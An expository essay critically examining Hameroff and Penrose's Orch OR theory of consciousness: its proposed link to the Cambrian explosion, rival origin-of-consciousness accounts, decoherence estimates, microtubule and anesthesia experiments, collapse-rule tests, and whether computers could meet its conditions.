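Others besides Hameroff have linked the Cambrian with the origin of minds. Feinberg and Mallatt proposed in *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* (2013) that consciousness requires a brain that maps the world. In a fish's visual system, for instance, neighbouring points in the scene activate neighbouring groups of neurons, and the brain combines this map with maps from other senses. All living vertebrates have such maps, including lampreys, whose lineage split off very early, so Feinberg and Mallatt inferred that the first vertebrates also had them, more than 520 million years ago.

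Feinberg and Mallatt could support their proposal with fossils of early fish-like animals that have eyes, and with comparisons of the brains and genes of living species. Hameroff has no comparable evidence, since rock preserves neither superpositions nor microtubules that could be counted. The two proposals also differ on which animals were conscious. Nematodes have no eyes or elaborate sensory maps, so they fail Feinberg and Mallatt's test for consciousness.

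Their argument is mainly about when consciousness began, and they had to assume that the right kind of brain produces experience. The Royal Society of Biology's review of their later book, *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness*, praises their account of how brains became more complex but calls it at best consistent with the emergence of consciousness. Hameroff could fairly make the same complaint. Orch OR is at least an attempt to specify which physical events are experiences, although it does so by postulate.

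The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka made a stronger causal claim. They start from what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of sights and smells predicts food, remember it across a delay, build further associations on it and revise what it has learned if the food turns bad. They treat the ability as a sign of consciousness because it seems to require many capacities people associate with experience, such as combining information from different senses and assigning value to things.

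They also argued in 2010 that associative learning helped drive the Cambrian explosion. An animal that learns can exploit a new food or habitat within its lifetime, and its predators and prey then have to respond. Natural selection can later favour offspring that need less learning to do the same thing. Hameroff thought behaviour could steer evolution by the same mechanism, but with quantum collapse in place of learning.

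Researchers can test for this kind of learning in living animals and then look for the relevant brain regions in fossils. Mind Matters (2021) quotes Ginsburg, Jablonka and Anna Zeligowski on fossil arthropods and vertebrates with "brain structures that could support UAL and consciousness", where UAL means unlimited associative learning. The fossils do not record learning, however. Someone could also accept that learning drove evolution but doubt that learning requires consciousness. That doubt would not undermine the claim that learning drove evolution, whereas Hameroff's argument has no cause without consciousness.

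Trestman avoids the problem by focusing on cognition. He argued that animals with eyes, movable limbs and active lives needed to keep track of their own bodies in space, and that this ability helps explain the diversity of the groups that had it. A fossil with jointed legs and large eyes is direct evidence of the kind of body he described, and Cambrian tracks record some of what such animals did. Hameroff's small worms might also have left trails, but a trail looks the same whether or not the animal that made it had conscious moments, so it cannot support Hameroff's explanation over one based on muscles and reflexes.

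### Feeling before life

In more recent work, Hameroff gives feeling a much earlier role. Chemists think oily molecules in the waters of the early Earth gathered into tiny droplets. Hameroff and colleagues proposed that superpositions formed among ring-shaped parts of these molecules and collapsed, producing proto-conscious moments, a few of which were pleasant. On this account, the molecules then tended to settle into arrangements that produced more pleasure, and life arose and evolved as a way of getting better feelings.

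They plan to look for relevant structures in samples from the asteroid Bennu. In computer simulations, a carbon-rich molecule from the Murchison meteorite assembled into cylinders that resembled microtubules and bound to RNA, a relative of DNA. If real samples behave similarly and show quantum effects, the team will expose them to anesthetic gases and see whether the effects weaken in proportion to each gas's strength in people. A positive result would be interesting chemistry, but it would not show that the molecules felt anything or that pleasure had arranged them, since stable arrangements of molecules last longer than unstable ones anyway.

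The proposal also conflicts with the 2014 review, in which Hameroff and Penrose described proto-conscious events as having no meaning and no non-computational influence. If that is right, it is hard to see how such an event could be pleasant in a way that guided molecules towards repeating it.

In 1998 Hameroff thought that single cells managed without pleasure and that felt motivation was a new advantage of Cambrian animals. He and his colleagues now propose that pleasure motivated simple creatures before there were brains. If feelings have guided evolution from the start, they cannot be what changed in the Cambrian. Hameroff could still argue that Cambrian animals were the first to have experiences that were organised and carried information about the world. But better-organised experience could have developed gradually over billions of years, and he would need a new reason why it made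 such a difference 540 million years ago.

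## Could any organism or computer cross the threshold?

Orch OR sets three conditions for a conscious moment. A system must have enough displaced mass in superposition, keep that superposition isolated until it reaches the threshold, and organise it so that it processes information. By Hameroff's figures, a worm has to keep its superposition isolated for about half a second and a single cell for 50 seconds, so his tubulin counts matter only if microtubules can stay isolated that long. None of the conditions requires nerve cells or life, so they apply to machines as well.

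### How long can a microtubule stay in superposition?

Max Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would survive for about 10⁻¹³ seconds. He considered a kink, a place where the electrical polarisation of the tubulins flips direction, that was in two places at once, at least a microtubule's width apart. Each version of the kink pulls differently on the ions in the surrounding fluid, so their motion carries a record of where the kink is, which destroys the superposition. Tegmark counted only the nearest ion and ignored collisions with water molecules, so he thought the true time would be even shorter. A half-second conscious moment is about five trillion times as long as his estimate.

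Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002) replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules? Decoherence and Biological Feasibility* that Tegmark had tested a model nobody held. In Orch OR, each atomic nucleus is a few femtometres from its copy, about ten million times closer than the two versions of Tegmark's kink. They also replaced the kink's large electric charge with the weaker influence of tubulin's dipole (its separated positive and negative charges) and accounted for water weakening electric forces. With these corrections, Tegmark's formula gave a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. (Hameroff and Penrose later quoted this result as 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds, and Ma and Wang as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.) If actin gel and ordered water also kept stray ions away from a whole bundle of microtubules, the time would rise to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second.

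The correction for distance is fair, and Tegmark's figure does not refute Orch OR as Hameroff and Penrose describe it. But the corrected decoherence times are still too short for a worm. Without the extra shielding, they are at least 5,000 times shorter than the half second required. With it, the best case is a tenth of a second. A superposition needs about five billion tubulins to collapse that quickly, several times as many as a nematode's nervous system probably contains. The best case also relies on actin gel, which Hameroff and Penrose later considered unnecessary.

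Neither estimate is secure. Hagan and colleagues pointed out that Tegmark's formula predicts shorter survival at lower temperatures, whereas real quantum states usually last longer in the cold. They acknowledged that their corrected formula has the same flaw.

The size of the superposition causes a more serious problem. Hagan and colleagues used the dipole of a single tubulin, but Orch OR needs a billion or more tubulins to share one superposition, and a disturbance to any of them can end it for all. In his calculation for nerve cells, Tegmark allowed for this by dividing the survival time by the number of ions involved. If the same applies to tubulins, doubling their number halves both the time the superposition has to last and the time it can last. A larger nervous system would then be no closer to the threshold than a single cell, and Hameroff would lose his reason for thinking that animals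 were the first to cross it.

Orch OR therefore needs a form of protection that works better as the superposition grows. Hagan and colleagues suggested that cells might supply energy fast enough to maintain the quantum state, as a laser does, and that the spiral arrangement of tubulins might allow error correction like that used in quantum computers. Either mechanism would help, but nobody has shown that cells use one to protect a billion tubulins.

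### Experiments on microtubules and anesthesia

Hameroff and Penrose relied instead on measurements by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, which found that microtubules conduct alternating current unusually well at certain frequencies. They took the effect at one of these frequencies, 10 kilohertz, as evidence of quantum coherence lasting 10⁻⁴ seconds. But a wine glass also responds strongly at certain frequencies without being in a superposition. The group has since reported that microtubule vibrations influence the firing of living neurons. Ma and Wang consider this important but note that other laboratories have yet to establish that such effects meet Orch OR's conditions in a living brain.

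In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, Kalra, Benny and colleagues (2023), including Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far energy from ultraviolet light travels through a microtubule. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and briefly glows. The team attached different amounts of a dye that drains energy from tryptophan, then timed how quickly the glow faded to calculate how far the energy had moved. It travelled about 6.6 nanometres, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 in simulations of ordinary hopping between amino acids. The anesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres.

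Even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin. Ma and Wang think quantum coherence explains the result more naturally than ordinary hopping, but Kalra and colleagues suggested that their simulation might be inaccurate for amino acids that are very close together. They also thought cells were unlikely to use the effect. The experiment tracked energy moving between electrons for a few billionths of a second, whereas a conscious moment in Orch OR requires displaced nuclei in a vast number of tubulins.

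Wiest and Puniani rely more on a 2024 paper by Babcock and colleagues, who reported superradiance in microtubules at room temperature. In superradiance, many molecules share absorbed energy and emit light together, more strongly than they would separately. The effect involved tens of thousands of tryptophans and grew stronger in larger structures. This is good evidence that warmth does not rule out every collective quantum effect in microtubules. But the molecules shared an electronic excitation, which does not put a large mass in two places. Superradiance also makes molecules emit light sooner, so the shared state ends faster.

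*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes repeating Babcock's measurements with isoflurane, propofol and xenon at the concentrations doctors use. If the anesthetics weakened the superradiance, that would strengthen the case that they act on microtubules. But the experiment would not test whether gravity causes a superposition to collapse.

Michael Wiest's laboratory tested the link between microtubules and anesthesia in rats. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight male rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, then measured how long each rat breathed isoflurane before it could no longer turn itself upright. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer than they had before the drug, with seven of the eight showing a delay. The researchers timing them did not know which injections contained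 the drug.

Every drug session came after the control sessions, which weakens the result because the rats might have developed a tolerance to the anesthetic. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 seconds. But four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over a longer series of sessions. When the team left out eight outlying measurements, the drug's estimated effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, almost entirely within the 40 seconds they had allowed for tolerance. An experiment that gave the drug to half the rats from the start would be more convincing.

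Ma and Wang report that another study found broadly similar effects in mice with different drugs, and that surgical patients who had previously received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy responded differently to inhaled anesthetics. Microtubules may well be involved in anesthesia, but they also transport materials that synapses need, so a drug that acts on them could change a rat's response to anesthetics without any quantum effect. Anesthetics also stop movement in plants and single-celled organisms, so responding to them is not a reliable sign of consciousness.

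### Has anyone tested the collapse rule?

Orch OR also needs Penrose's rule for collapse to be correct. The physicist Lajos Diósi had independently reached a similar formula for the lifetime of a superposition, and went further by describing how the collapse happens. In Diósi's version, a random process constantly jostles all matter, even matter that is not in a superposition. This jostling should make charged particles give off faint radiation.

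In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for this radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under an Italian mountain that blocks nearly all cosmic rays. They ran a germanium detector for about 62 days and recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with 506 expected from known sources. They found no convincing sign of the predicted radiation.

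The more spread out each nucleus's mass is, the less radiation there should be. To fit the measurements, the spread would have to be at least 5.4×10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times the actual spread of nuclei in the germanium. This rules out Diósi's process if it uses the real spread. A later experiment with the XENONnT dark-matter detector raised the minimum to 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ metres.

The radiation measurements do not rule out Penrose's version because he never described a process that would produce radiation. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, including Diósi, conclude in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) that the lifetime formula by itself "was not tested at all". In *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023), McQueen explains that Penrose thinks a collapse acts backward in time, so the particle turns out to have been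 well located all along and receives no sudden push. Penrose has not yet given this idea an exact mathematical form, and his version has not been ruled out partly because it makes fewer predictions.

The spread of the nuclei is a problem for Penrose too. McQueen reports a calculation that a 25-millisecond conscious moment would need 4×10²³ tubulins, instead of 2×10¹⁰, in Diósi's version with a spread large enough to fit the Gran Sasso result. The whole human brain has about 10²⁰, by Hameroff and Penrose's 2014 figures. Penrose proposed using the real quantum spread of the particles, which is smaller, but Hameroff and Penrose's tubulin counts assume nuclei only 2.5×10⁻¹⁵ metres in size. When the displacement is much smaller than the spread, the number of tubulins needed grows with the cube of the spread. If nuclei in tubulin were as spread out as those in the germanium, a 25-millisecond moment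 would need roughly 3×10²⁰ tubulins, about three times the number in the brain. A worm's half-second moment would need about 1.5×10¹⁹, which is 15 percent of the number in a human brain and far more than any worm has.

A direct test would put a sizeable object in two places at once and see whether it collapses in the time Penrose's theory predicts. Penrose and colleagues proposed using a tiny mirror with a mass of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, which should collapse within a few thousandths of a second. Physicists cannot yet isolate such a mirror well enough. A billion tubulins have about a fifth of the mirror's mass, so Hameroff's hypothesis requires Cambrian worms to have held a comparable mass in two places at once inside warm, wet cells, though the two places would be much closer together.

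### A faster version that leaves out worms

In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose suggested a way to shorten the time microtubules must stay isolated. When two musical notes differ slightly in pitch, a listener hears a slow pulse, or beat, at the difference between their frequencies. Similarly, microtubule vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would produce a beat 40 times a second. The superpositions could collapse after 10⁻⁸ seconds, while conscious moments followed the slower beat. This would also explain why brain rhythms are fairly regular. In the older scheme, each conscious moment is a single collapse, and collapses come at irregular intervals because T is only an average.

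A superposition this short is easier to sustain, but it needs far more mass. Cutting T from half a second to 10⁻⁸ seconds multiplies the tubulin required by 50 million, to about 5×10¹⁶. Hameroff and Penrose estimated that this would take roughly a billion neurons, or one percent of the human brain. No early Cambrian animal had anything like that many. A rat has only about 200 million, so the animals in Khan's experiment would also fall short. If a superposition becomes more fragile in proportion to its size, the shorter time may not make isolation easier.

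Hameroff and Penrose called the new, fast scheme tentative and kept the older, slow one. In the same review, they used the fast scheme to answer objections about decoherence and the slow one, with conscious moments up to a minute apart, to suggest that Cambrian worms were conscious. The fast scheme could apply to humans and the slow one to worms, since different amounts of tubulin give different times. But worms would then still need the long isolation that the fast scheme was meant to avoid.

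### Digital and quantum computers

According to Orch OR, an ordinary digital computer is not conscious, no matter how fast its chips are or what program it runs, including an advanced AI model. Engineers design its circuits so that each bit has a definite value. Electrons in the chip may briefly enter superpositions, but these collapse through contact with their surroundings and are not part of the computation. Under Orch OR, these collapses would be proto-conscious events, like those in a rock.

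A digital simulation of a worm's brain fails to cross the threshold for the same reason. The program could track every tubulin, calculate E and report when the worm would reach the threshold. But the computer would only store numbers that describe the displaced mass, without displacing it.

Hameroff also thinks most estimates of the brain's computing power are far too low. In the 2014 review, he and Penrose supposed that a neuron has a billion tubulins, each switching ten million times a second. One neuron would then perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, as many as a conventional estimate gives for the whole brain. If this were right, copying a human brain would require about 100 billion times more computing than that estimate suggests. Yet Hameroff thinks no amount of computing would be enough for consciousness.

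Quantum computers are closer to meeting the conditions, because they hold organised information in superposition and engineers work hard to isolate them. But they displace very little mass. By Hameroff's figures, a single superposed atom takes about a million years to reach the threshold, so a thousand atoms would take about a thousand years, even if the computer fully separated every nucleus from its copy. The actual displacement is normally much smaller, and no computation lasts nearly that long. A calculation also normally ends with a measurement, which links the superposition to a large device and makes it collapse at random before it can reach the threshold by itself.

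A different design could avoid both problems. The carbon calculation behind Hameroff's counts implies that a half-second moment needs about 2×10⁻¹³ kilograms of suitably displaced matter, a speck a few micrometres across. An engineer might build such a device from diamond or silicon, use it for a quantum computation and leave it undisturbed until its superposition collapsed. If the device met all three conditions, it would be conscious according to Orch OR, even though it would not be alive or contain microtubules.

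It is unclear how much organisation the device would need. Penrose's proposed mirror could have enough mass and isolation, but it would not process information, so its collapse would presumably be only proto-conscious. Hameroff and Penrose require a superposition to be "adequately organized, imbued with cognitive information", but give no way to measure this. If engineers added a simple quantum circuit to the mirror, the theory would not determine whether it had become conscious.

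In his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing*, written before he worked with Penrose, Hameroff imagined moving human minds into artificial arrays of microtubules. Orch OR allows for something like this, but besides holding a copy of the mind's pattern of information, the array would have to keep its superpositions isolated until they collapsed by themselves.

### Does the material matter?

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. Tegmark's estimate that superpositions in the brain disappear almost immediately supports part of this view. If the estimate is right, he argued, there is nothing fundamentally wrong with modelling the brain as a classical neural network. If functionalism is also correct, a computer that reproduced the right processing would be conscious.

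The philosopher David Chalmers defended a similar conclusion by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, so they keep insisting that they see colours and feel pain. If consciousness faded as the neurons were replaced, the person would be badly wrong about their own experience without any fault in their reasoning. Chalmers thought this implausible and concluded that the person would stay conscious.

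Penrose can reply that no digital chip could do the same job as a neuron, because conscious understanding involves something no computer can calculate. On his view, replacing neurons with chips would eventually change how a person thinks and behaves. This makes the disagreement partly testable. If engineers replaced brain tissue with digital parts and found no change in the person's abilities, the result would count against Penrose's argument.

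The reply is much weaker for Cambrian worms, which lacked that kind of understanding even by Hameroff and Penrose's account. A digital replacement might therefore do everything an early worm did, including learning to avoid harm, yet be unconscious according to Orch OR. If a worm without consciousness could behave in exactly the same way, natural selection would not have favoured the conscious one.
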